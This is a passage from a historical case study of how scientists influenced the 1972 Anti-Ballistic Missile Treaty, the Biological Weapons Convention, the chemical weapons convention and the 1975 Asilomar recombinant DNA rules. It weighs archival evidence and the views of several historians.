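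An arms race like the one in this example did happen. The Soviet Union began to deploy interceptors around Moscow in 1962–63 and eventually built 64. In response, according to von Hippel, the United States developed missiles with multiple warheads and added thousands of warheads to its arsenal. Yet American officials thought the Moscow system was weak. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) quotes Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff, who wrote in May 1966 that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm it. It later emerged that the Soviet designers had planned for only six or seven incoming missiles. Such a disproportionate response suggests that the Americans had other motives as well, but the Moscow interceptors gave them a justification.

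### Changing Soviet minds, 1964

The strategic stability argument did not originate at Pugwash. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the idea of nuclear arms control to a network of American experts. The US government adopted their theories as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. Adler finds that the network was a collection of factions with some common ground against their rivals, which counts somewhat against Cross's hypothesis that an expert group needs strong internal cohesion. Martin finds no evidence that the Pugwash meetings produced new policy ideas on missile defence. The Americans were already worried about it when they arrived, and they set out to persuade the Soviet participants.

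The main account of how they did so is Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Russian archives and interviews with Russian and Western participants. Evangelista argues that foreign scientists and activists sometimes played a crucial role in Soviet policy by bringing information and ideas into a closed society.

In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American case, although the sources on his views vary. Later that year, after further informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who had met him before and after the change credited those meetings, so the testimony comes partly from the people who did the persuading. Martin still considers it highly likely that the meetings changed some Soviet minds, and infers that if the head of the delegation came round, others probably did too.

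Soviet scientists later said much the same. In 1983, after President Reagan announced a new missile defence programme, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to American colleagues about it. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* in Physics Today, they recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences would be futile and counterproductive. The committee had a motive to flatter the Americans, since it wanted them to oppose Reagan's programme, but flattery alone would hardly have required such a specific memory.

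The American argument would have seemed strange to many of the Soviet scientists at first. The Soviet military was still planning to strike first if an American attack appeared imminent, so its planners had little reason to worry about incentives to do so. Soviet scientists could read the American debate in journals, but those articles considered what was good for the United States. In person, the Americans could explain why limits would also serve the Soviet Union, and return to the subject when their listeners were unconvinced. The Soviet scientists also knew them well enough to judge whether they were sincere.

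Some Soviet citizens came to oppose missile defences without attending Pugwash, by thinking for themselves and reading American authors. That suggests the idea would eventually have reached Moscow anyway. Evangelista points out, however, that these people were unusually independent in their views of Soviet policy.

The large conferences were not enough for this kind of persuasion. At the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow, participants proposed a smaller American-Soviet group, usually called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group in English. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 until the group ended in 1975. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, credits the group and the Pugwash conferences with radically changing the Soviet leadership's position on missile defence. He attributes their success to raising an important subject at the right moment,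 building lasting networks, and looking for shared interests.

The Soviet state was probably listening to the meetings in Moscow. The American physicist Richard Garwin recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that the Soviet members sometimes left the Americans alone in the meeting room. A Soviet colleague assured the Americans that no word would be missed, which they took to mean that someone was recording them.

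### Glassboro and Moscow, 1967

Three years after the first conversations, the Soviet leadership still defended missile defences in public and in private. In June 1967 President Johnson met Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at Glassboro, New Jersey. In the morning Kosygin told Johnson that the excessive growth of offensive weapons did far more than missile defences to cause tension. Over lunch the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons, but Kosygin did not quite agree. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records that in the afternoon Kosygin told Johnson he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. McNamara believed this difference in cost meant that a defence could never win the race. Kosygin thought it a commercial way to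 discuss the subject. Time's *Foreign Relations* reported that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave the standard answer that his country needed missile defences for protection.

By the time of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the treaty, Soviet negotiators were proposing extensive limits on missile defences. The Soviet government had also begun to justify such limits, publicly and privately, with the same strategic reasoning the American scientists had used.

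The change was large, but smaller than the exchange at Glassboro suggests. Kosygin asked what mankind would gain from a ban on defences while offensive weapons kept multiplying, and said he would agree with McNamara if the two were considered together. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him repeating two days later that he could not accept talks about defensive systems alone. He also saw little chance of progress on disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

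The Soviet scientists were also divided. At a conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences and a military official in the same delegation argued against them. Such public disagreement within a Soviet delegation was unusual. It attracted the attention of political leaders in Moscow, and may have done so more effectively than a unanimous report would have.

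In October Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, invited a group of Americans to Moscow to discuss missile defence. Doty wrote to McNamara that month that he had heard Kosygin had approved the idea (National Security Archive, 1967). On 5 December the group met officials from the State Department and the arms control agency. Most of the group thought the best result would be to bring the Soviet government to official talks, according to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (National Security Archive, 1967).

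The study group met from 28 to 30 December. National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* contains the confidential American record. Doty began by calling deterrence an unpleasant code to live by but one that had worked. Thin defences would not be dangerous, he said, but since neither side could be sure that the other's would stay thin, each would assess them conservatively and overreact. Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained that the Soviet defences had made it hard for American opponents of missile defence to win the argument at home. Alexander Shchukin, a Soviet academician, asked whether missile defence had caused the United States to develop multiple warheads. George Rathjens, another American, said that it had, and that the Americans were perhaps overreacting. Ruina added that the other side might see the new warheads as a first-strike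 force, although the Americans had designed them to get through defences.

The Soviet participants also pressed their own views. Vladimir Khvostov was pleased that the Americans now wanted to discuss offence and defence together, which he said was very different from what he had heard at the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Wiesner conceded that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess the effects of missile defence. The Soviet side had been asking for years to include both, as Kosygin had at Glassboro, so the Americans had also moved some way towards the Soviet position. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa pointed out that Americans had long praised submarine missiles because an enemy could not find them, and asked why they objected to Soviet mobile missiles on land. Rathjens replied that the other side could count submarines while they were being built, whereas mobile missiles were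 harder to see. Kapitsa also called the Vietnam War a great gulf between the two sides, and Millionshchikov could not imagine an arms agreement while it lasted.

The participants were well connected. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* shows that the Americans included, besides Wiesner, current and former members of the President's Science Advisory Committee. Another American participant was Henry Kissinger, who would become President Nixon's national security adviser and handle much of the final bargaining with Moscow. Several Soviet observers sat silently in the back row, and Martin reports that government officials attended. Doty told his hosts that his group's views were close to those of the Johnson administration.

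Soviet scientists who attended Pugwash had opportunities to take the argument to the leadership, through personal and institutional links with Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, with Kosygin, and with members of the commission that dealt with arms control. Some of their superiors in the Academy were also close to the leadership. Von Hippel names Millionshchikov and the fusion physicist Lev Artsimovich as the two who helped to persuade the government. But there is very little direct evidence of a scientist making the case to Brezhnev or Kosygin. This is unsurprising given Soviet secrecy, and Rubinson's review notes that the private nature of Pugwash and its lack of a central archive add to the difficulty. The argument reached Soviet scientists through private conversations, and if it then reached the leaders, it did so privately too, without any public declaration.

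### What the treaty allowed

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each country could have two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each, at either location. The two governments signed the treaty alongside a separate agreement on offensive missiles, which met the Soviet demand to deal with both offensive and defensive weapons.

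The treaty's limits required little sacrifice from either country. The Soviet Union was building a site around Moscow and did not want one at a missile field. The United States was building a site near Grand Forks to protect its missiles, and Congress had little interest in paying to defend Washington, according to the National Security Archive's account of the treaty. The American arrangement fits the scientists' reasoning better than the Soviet one, because interceptors that guard missiles make retaliation more certain.

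American scientists also influenced the outcome by arguing openly at home. In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Garwin published a major article on missile defence in *Scientific American*. Residents objected to the Army's plan to place nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities. According to von Hippel, Congress began to listen to the scientific critics once the public was involved, and Nixon had to trade away the American system to obtain limits on the Soviet one. The public campaign thus achieved what private meetings could not, but Soviet scientists had no part in it.

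### Why the Soviet leaders agreed

Soviet leaders may have had reasons of their own to sign. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms agreement with the United States, and Martin and Evangelista both consider this a significant motive. It explains why Moscow negotiated better than it explains why Moscow was willing to limit missile defences in particular. Martin doubts that leaders who expected their defences to work would have given them up just to improve relations.

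Soviet leaders may also have concluded that the defences would not work. In that case they gave up almost nothing by signing the treaty, and could have done so without accepting the argument about stability. The evidence on this point is mixed. Kaufman (1994), in *Organizational Politics and Change in Soviet Military Policy*, notes that one Soviet marshal was optimistic about missile defence in these years and another more pessimistic. Kaufman's own explanation is that civilian leaders overruled the military by using a "policy handle", his term for redefining an issue so that it no longer belongs to the generals alone. They treated missile defence as a matter of relations with the United States, which civilians could decide. Scientists might have helped to redefine the issue in this way, but diplomats could have done so too.

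The scientists may also have contributed to Soviet doubts about whether missile defence would work. The Americans had told their Soviet colleagues that it was futile as well as dangerous, because a determined attacker could defeat it cheaply. If American physicists helped persuade Soviet advisers of this, Pugwash would deserve some credit even if the leaders cared only about whether the system worked. Soviet engineers also had the failures of their own projects to learn from, and no surviving evidence shows which influence was greater.

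Of the other possible influences on the Soviet leaders, American officials are the hardest to rule out, because they made the same case as the scientists directly. On 16 January 1964, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, suggested over lunch to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, that both countries could renounce major missile defences. PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024) quotes Dobrynin's account of the conversation from his memoir. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was still sceptical that month. British ministers raised the subject with Kosygin in February 1967, McNamara did so in June, and the Americans had many more chances in the official talks that came later. The scientists may have been more persuasive, because their listeners had less reason to suspect a trick. But Doty's group held much the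 same views as the administration, so the scientists' influence is hard to separate from that of the officials.

The signatories could have different reasons for signing. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements serve several purposes at once, and that supporters of the 1972 treaty advanced disarmament, stability and their own side's advantage together. Soviet leaders may have talked about strategic stability because the Americans wanted to hear it.

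Martin finds two possibilities about equally likely. In one, the leaders' technical advisers had all given up on missile defence, and the leaders would have accepted limits whether or not they believed such defences were destabilising. In the other, which is Evangelista's view, some misplaced optimism about the technology remained, and the scientists' warnings were crucial in persuading the leaders to accept limits. Martin nevertheless describes the case as a plausible big win for Track II diplomacy.

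Readers who commented on the study questioned that conclusion. One asked how a fifty-fifty judgement about whether the scientists mattered could support the claim that such dialogues can have "very large effects". Martin's own account suggests that Soviet leaders were already strongly inclined towards limits, in which case the scientists may only have raised the chance of an agreement that was likely anyway. The judgement and the claim are compatible if the treaty was important enough, since even a fifty-fifty chance that a few dozen meetings brought it about would be a large expected benefit. That does not prove that the meetings had this effect.

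Another commenter, a doctoral researcher on arms control, objected that Martin may have chosen the case because it was a success. Martin replied that the study was meant to show how much a dialogue can achieve at its best, and how, rather than what a typical one achieves. That is a fair defence of studying the case, but it does not make the causal claim more certain. The study also takes much of its evidence from Evangelista, so its agreement with him on many points adds little independent support.

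Martin thought the scientists were probably needed for the Soviet side to propose extensive limits and be enthusiastic about them, but that Moscow might have accepted an American proposal during bargaining without them. The evidence supports a similarly limited claim. American scientists very probably convinced influential Soviet colleagues, who probably made the leadership more receptive. The chance that the Soviet Union would have signed without the scientists is about even, and a treaty with looser limits or a later date is as plausible an alternative as no treaty.

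### After 1972

The treaty slowed the arms race less than the strategic stability argument might suggest. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build an effective nationwide defence. Martin thinks the main benefit was political, because the two governments had made their first bilateral arms control agreement and had at least professed the same view of deterrence, which made later talks easier.

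In the 1980s the Soviet Union began building an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, although the treaty required such radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards. American officials claimed that the radar was meant to direct a missile defence. In 1987 Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist behind the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, arranged for American scientists and members of Congress to visit the site at a few hours' notice. They concluded that the radar had nothing to do with directing a missile defence, though its location still violated the treaty.

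By then the pressure against the treaty was coming mainly from Washington. After Reagan's 1983 announcement, Soviet scientists had asked their American colleagues, in effect, whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. Von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, answered that they had not, and went to Moscow to discuss it. The two groups of scientists still agreed, but they did not decide American policy. During the 1990s a small, well-placed group of Republicans in Congress pressed for a national missile defence and for abandoning the treaty. The United States withdrew in 2002, despite the objections of Russia, China and many of its own allies. A Pugwash occasional paper (2002) attributes the withdrawal partly to the Republican group's success.

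## The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972

On 10 April 1972, six weeks before the missile treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and many other states signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It was the first treaty to require its members to give up a weapon of mass destruction entirely. Biologists had been working towards such a ban for years, at Pugwash meetings and inside the American government. The convention put nobody in charge of checking compliance, and the Soviet Union violated it almost at once.

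### From a statement to trial inspections

Pugwash first devoted a conference to chemical and biological weapons in August 1959. Four of the twenty-six participants came from the Soviet Union, and one of them, the chemist Mikhail Dubinin, disclosed the approximate lethal dose of a new family of nerve gases, a figure that the US Army kept secret for another twenty years. The participants agreed unanimously on a statement, which *Nature* printed as *Pugwash International Conference of Scientists* (Thibault, Lwoff and colleagues, 1959). They wanted every state to join the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession, and governments to stop keeping microbiology secret. They thought inspection would be "incomparably more difficult" than for nuclear weapons. They did not propose further work, and Pugwash did not return to the subject for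 several years.

Perry Robinson (1998), a chemist who had worked on the project since 1968, traces the revival in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* to conversations on a beach during the 1963 conference in Dubrovnik. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had just visited an agency in Paris whose inspectors checked West European laboratories for germ weapons, an arrangement that dated from West Germany's rearmament. The group on the beach proposed trying the same inspections on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Pugwash set up a study group on biological warfare in 1964, partly so that biologists could work without physicists dominating the discussion. In 1962, a Pugwash working group had concluded that the procedures proposed for eliminating nuclear weapons would also work for biological ones.

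The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which the Swedish parliament founded in 1966 with advice from Pugwash, took over the trial inspections. SIPRI's *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1975) describes them. The organisers approached 22 European laboratories and vaccine or drug factories, and 14 accepted, including sites in Prague, Warsaw, London, Lyon and Stockholm. The inspections did not cover any sites in the United States or the Soviet Union. Small teams, which mixed scientists from East and West where visas allowed, usually spent a day or two at each site. The director filled in a questionnaire about the organisms, equipment and staff, including the staff's vaccinations, and the inspectors then toured the building. Nobody refused to show them anything they thought relevant. The inspections cost SIPRI about $11,000.

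The inspectors also wanted sealed instruments that would run between visits, like the "black boxes" that Pugwash had proposed for earthquakes. A growing culture gives off heat in a characteristic pattern, so a recorder attached to a fermentation tank might show that a factory had switched from making a vaccine to botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. No such device existed, and SIPRI could not afford to develop one.

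The trials could not show whether inspectors would catch a cheat. The organisers admitted to choosing easy cases where they had personal contacts, and the laboratories knew the date weeks in advance. Setting up a secret production line for the inspectors to find would have cost about $100,000, so SIPRI instead asked scientists to guess the chance that a team that had already visited a laboratory five times would discover it was secretly making, for example, ten kilograms of virulent microbial paste. The average of the 51 answers was about one in two, though people who had not joined the inspections were less optimistic. Many of the answers came from people who had helped to run the project. A real programme would have needed far more than ten kilograms, which should have made it easier to find.

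Two commissioned reports drew on the same circle of scientists. In 1969 experts from several countries, including both superpowers, reported to the UN secretary-general on the effects of chemical and biological weapons, after SIPRI had sent them its draft chapters. Martin Kaplan, the World Health Organization (WHO) official who led the Pugwash work, organised the WHO's own submission and then expanded it into a book. The book estimated that 50 kilograms of anthrax spores, released upwind of a city of half a million people, might kill 95,000 of them. The two reports gave diplomats in Geneva a common set of facts, although by 1971 the negotiators had decided against any serious system of verification.

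### Meselson and Nixon's decision

Meselson had come to the subject through a summer job at the American arms control agency in 1963. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls that an officer at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland, showed him a plant for making anthrax spores. The officer said the spores would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop, since most countries could not afford nuclear weapons and the United States, which could, had nothing to gain from showing the world a cheap way to destroy a city.

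Before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in April 1969, Meselson added a military argument, which he published as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. Germs take days to make people ill and do not damage missiles, so a nuclear power under biological attack could still retaliate with its full arsenal. Between nuclear powers such weapons were "useless and foolish", though they might suit small, poor countries. His case for giving them up assumed that other governments would be less likely to want a weapon if the United States did without it.

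That spring President Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of the whole policy, and Nixon ordered one. There were clear political reasons for the review. Nerve gas from an Army test had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep in Utah the year before. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the United States was one of the few industrial powers outside the Geneva Protocol. *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (Nixon Foundation, 2012) also mentions a petition against biological weapons that Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign.

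Meselson knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard, and had introduced him to arms control thinking about germ weapons at a Pugwash gathering in 1967. Now Meselson wrote papers for him. Twenty-nine specialists, including a member of Kissinger's staff, met near Harvard in July 1969. Slater, the president of the Salk Institute, reported to Kissinger that the group thought biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent, but that a limited stock of chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable (Slater 1969). Kissinger replied that the government's own study was already well under way.

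On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stocks. He also promised never to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons, and said he would send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, but he kept the chemical stockpile. His distinction between biological and chemical weapons was close to the one drawn at the July meeting. Military planners could have reached it on their own, because chemical weapons offered a way to answer a Soviet chemical attack in Europe, while biological weapons offered little that nuclear weapons did not.

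The weapons had not failed technically. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the American programme had just come to fruition after 25 years. But the weapons' effects depended on the weather and the victims' health, and they worked too slowly for a battlefield. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, disliked giving up any option, but they do not seem to have valued this one enough to resist strongly.

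Meselson telephoned Kissinger on the evening of the announcement and asked whether his paper had been useful. According to the White House record of the call, held in the same archive as Slater's letter, Kissinger said it had, because it showed insiders and outsiders working together. His answer suggests that the paper may have been more useful as political support than as advice.

The evidence for Meselson's influence is better on toxins, which are poisons that living things make and chemists can sometimes copy. Nixon's announcement had left their status open. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, and Kissinger favoured a compromise that would ban toxins from living organisms and allow synthetic ones. Meselson sent Kissinger a paper in January 1970 arguing for a complete ban, and in February Nixon chose that option. By Meselson's account, Kissinger later told him that only the section on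 Nixon's credibility had mattered to the president. Meselson had built that section around a newspaper editorial's question about how a president could give up nerve gas and accept botulism.

Nixon would probably have given up germ weapons without Meselson, since they were a political embarrassment and nuclear weapons had made them largely redundant. The complete ban on toxins is much harder to imagine without him. The National Security Archive notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the renunciation in his memoirs, so they may not have thought they had given up much.

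### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had ended its own offensive programme in the 1950s. In 1968 it proposed that the negotiators in Geneva deal with biological weapons before chemical ones, and in 1969 it submitted a draft treaty. Perry Robinson reports that ministers had heard about the trial inspections from SIPRI and that its staff had encouraged them. In 1965 the Pugwash study group had favoured concentrating on biological weapons, because armies had not yet become attached to them. SIPRI, however, publicly opposed separating them from chemical weapons, fearing that it would seem to condone chemical warfare while American forces were using chemicals in Vietnam.

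The Soviet Union and its allies also wanted a single treaty. According to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, Nixon's renunciation made it easier for them and for neutral states to accept two treaties. In March 1971 the Soviet bloc submitted a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins, and on 5 August the superpowers submitted identical texts. Unlike with missile defence, there is no evidence that Soviet scientists brought about this change.

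Britain had wanted a stronger treaty. A minister told Parliament that the final text came directly from the Soviet redraft (Hansard, 1971). He was asked about a dropped provision under which the UN secretary-general would automatically have investigated complaints of biological attack. Newspaper headlines collected in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* show that Britain refused to sponsor the superpowers' draft in August 1971. The General Assembly approved the convention that December by 110 votes to none.

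States that join the convention must never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification, nor equipment for delivering them as weapons. The ban is defined by purpose rather than by a list of microbes, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and a factory may own the same tanks that a weapons plant would need. This keeps the ban up to date as biology advances, but an inspector has to judge intentions as well as equipment.

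The convention provides for no inspectors, no declarations and no organisation to run it. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Perry Robinson says that Washington and Moscow accepted this arrangement for different reasons. The Americans reasoned that a state that cheated would gain little against a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet government had always resisted foreign inspectors, and it soon had a large secret biological weapons programme to hide from them.

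### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme when it signed the convention. Over the next two years its leaders decided to expand the programme and created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medical products. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Biopreparat and the military's own laboratories worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and tried to engineer strains that would defeat antibiotics and vaccines.

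Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was a leading advocate of the secret Soviet programme and persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would transform germ weapons. He also wanted money for molecular biology, which had fallen behind the West under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and had Stalin's support. Soviet biologists attended the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the hazards of genetic engineering while the secret programme was adopting the same techniques.

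Another vice-president of the Academy, Mikhail Millionshchikov, had helped present the case against missile defence to the same leaders a few years earlier. Scientists with access to a closed government can thus promote a weapon as effectively as they can oppose one. Former members of the programme later recalled superiors telling them that the Americans were cheating too. This was false, but without inspections Soviet officials had no way to check.

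In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. Meselson, whom the American government consulted, thought for years that the meat story was plausible. In 1992 he took a team to Russia to investigate. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, in line with the wind on one day in early April. Livestock had died farther along the same line. The team established from this pattern that the laboratory had released the spores.

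It took thirteen years and the collapse of the Soviet state to settle what had happened at Sverdlovsk in 1979. If the convention had included a right of inspection, other governments could have asked to visit that year, and even a refusal would have been informative. The full extent of Biopreparat emerged only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British visitors to several of its institutes in 1991 concluded that the work was offensive, despite their hosts' evasions, but Pasechnik had told them what to look for. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Foreign inspectors never gained access to the military laboratories, so NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, says the programme "supposedly" closed that year.

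A country may therefore sign a treaty that no one can verify and then break it in secret, and its signature may even help it cheat by reassuring the others. Insisting on inspectors in 1971 would probably have meant no treaty, since Moscow would have refused. The United States lost nothing by signing because it had already renounced its biological weapons. The Soviet case is a much more serious warning for a government that still has a weapon and is considering giving it up in exchange for a rival's promise.

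### The chemical treaty and the missing protocol

The biological convention obliged its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. Those negotiations led to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans these weapons and provides for an international inspectorate in The Hague. Its inspectors watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles, and they regularly visit ordinary chemical plants. They have not prevented every violation. For example, Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, but investigators were able to document the use and identify Syria as responsible.

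Chemists did much to make inspection workable. A second Pugwash study group held 25 meetings between 1974 and 1992, with 312 participants from 38 countries. It ran trial inspections in five countries, including both German states, and its Finnish members helped laboratories compare methods for finding traces of nerve gas in dirty samples. The group and SIPRI also traced the world trade in thiodiglycol, a textile solvent that Iraq had bought to make mustard gas. Perry Robinson says the study influenced the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. Companies such as Shell and Bayer cooperated early, so they already knew what inspectors would want when the diplomats approached them. Perry Robinson thinks industry might have cooperated anyway, but more slowly and with more friction.

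According to Meselson, the American chemical industry helped with the negotiations because it wanted to improve its reputation, which Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, *Silent Spring*, had damaged. Monsanto and DuPont each released an employee to work on questions such as which samples an inspector might take, while also protecting their firms' interests.

British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* names the chemical convention, but not the biological one, among the treaties to which Pugwash working groups contributed. This fits the evidence, since the chemical group spent eighteen years working out treaty details that the negotiators then used, whereas governments left the results of the biological inspections out of the biological convention.

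Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical weapons. An army needs chemical weapons by the ton, and inspectors can trace their ingredients, whereas a germ programme can start from a single vial and grow what it needs in ordinary equipment. Even so, in 1994 the convention's members set up a negotiating group open to all of them, and in 1995 it began work on a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty. By the spring of 2001 its chairman had produced a complete draft that provided for declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July. American officials said that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose defence research and commercial secrets. In December they tried to end the group's mandate, and the talks collapsed.

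Meselson blames the pharmaceutical manufacturers' association, which he says opposed inspections without asking the companies. After the United States had withdrawn from the talks, Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug company Merck, told him over lunch that he would have welcomed inspections. Vagelos said a drug's price reflects research, trials and marketing, so a competitor would learn little of value from seeing the factory. He would still have kept inspectors out of the research laboratories. Vagelos was only one executive, and companies' support would not have answered the objection that inspections would miss cheats. Still, the chemical weapons negotiators had spent years talking to manufacturers before they needed the industry's consent.

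Compliance and verification stayed off the agenda until 2022, when the convention's members set up a working group on seven topics that included them. Dando and Whitby (2025) thought the convention was unlikely to be strengthened quickly, but expected it to eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons. The group met in August 2025 and February 2026, and CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) recorded only modest progress at the February session.

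Its ninth session, in August 2026, went better. The convention's support office calculated that delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft text. The draft concerns two new mechanisms, one for international cooperation and one for advice on science and technology. On verification it sets out only what further discussions might cover, so adopting it would not create any inspectors. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Richard Guthrie reports that the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before its mandate expires. Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better. He calls the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice because it would suit investigations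 of biological attacks, but it does not ban making the weapons.

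## Genetic engineering: Asilomar in 1975 and the gene-editing summits

While governments were negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention, biologists were learning to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared making a dangerous germ by accident, and in 1974 they paused the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 they agreed on safety rules at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Public funding bodies soon turned the rules into national regulations, but nobody negotiated a treaty. Forty years later scientists tried to restrain the editing of human embryos in a similar way, but one scientist went ahead anyway.

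### The pause of 1974

Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the pause, had himself planned one of the first worrying experiments. In 1971 he wanted to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some early polio vaccines, though there was no sign of extra cancers among recipients. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Berg dismissed the worry, then talked to colleagues and gave up the experiment a few months later.

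By 1973 many laboratories could do this kind of work. A newly isolated enzyme left "sticky" ends on the DNA it cut, and these would join to any other DNA that the same enzyme had cut. After the biochemist Herbert Boyer described the method at a conference that June, the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to take charge. Fredrickson (1991) describes what followed in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981.

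Berg's group met for one day in April 1974 and published its recommendations in July. It asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment voluntarily:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that their kind did not already have;
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

The group also asked the NIH director to set up a committee to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

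All eleven signatories were American, and several were leading users of the technique. Stanley Cohen, who had developed it with Boyer, was not in the original group. He feared that its members would restrict his field but not their own, and threatened to write a separate letter. Berg then invited him, Boyer and others to sign. This made the request more credible, because the signatories were giving up experiments they were well placed to do first.

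Some scientists complained, including the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson, who wished in *Nature* that the Americans had put things "less pompously". Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed. Secret violations can't be ruled out, but a university scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the result. Public funders also helped. That summer the French government's research agency imposed the same pause when it reviewed grants, and Britain's Medical Research Council appointed a working party.

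### Four days at Asilomar

*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. Fredrickson writes that the foreign participants came from 12 countries, though the list he prints covers 15. Berg chose the final list of invitees.

Five of the foreign participants came from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Their spokesman, Alexander Bayev, supported the agreement and said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarises an article by Cobb, reports that three Soviet participants hid their links to their country's secret germ weapons programme.

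Each group of specialists suspected that outsiders would write the restrictions for its field. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without the strict categories that one working group proposed. The British biologist Sydney Brenner asked whether anyone believed the work was completely free of hazard. He also promoted using bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive outside the laboratory, the idea that did most to make agreement possible. Participants designed a safer carrier overnight.

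On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described what might happen if someone fell ill. One suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up in charge of the rules. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened the scientists' determination to finish the job themselves. The organisers drafted a statement that night, and the next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. When Berg called for a vote on the whole text just before noon, only four or five people voted against it. Cohen, one of them, protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

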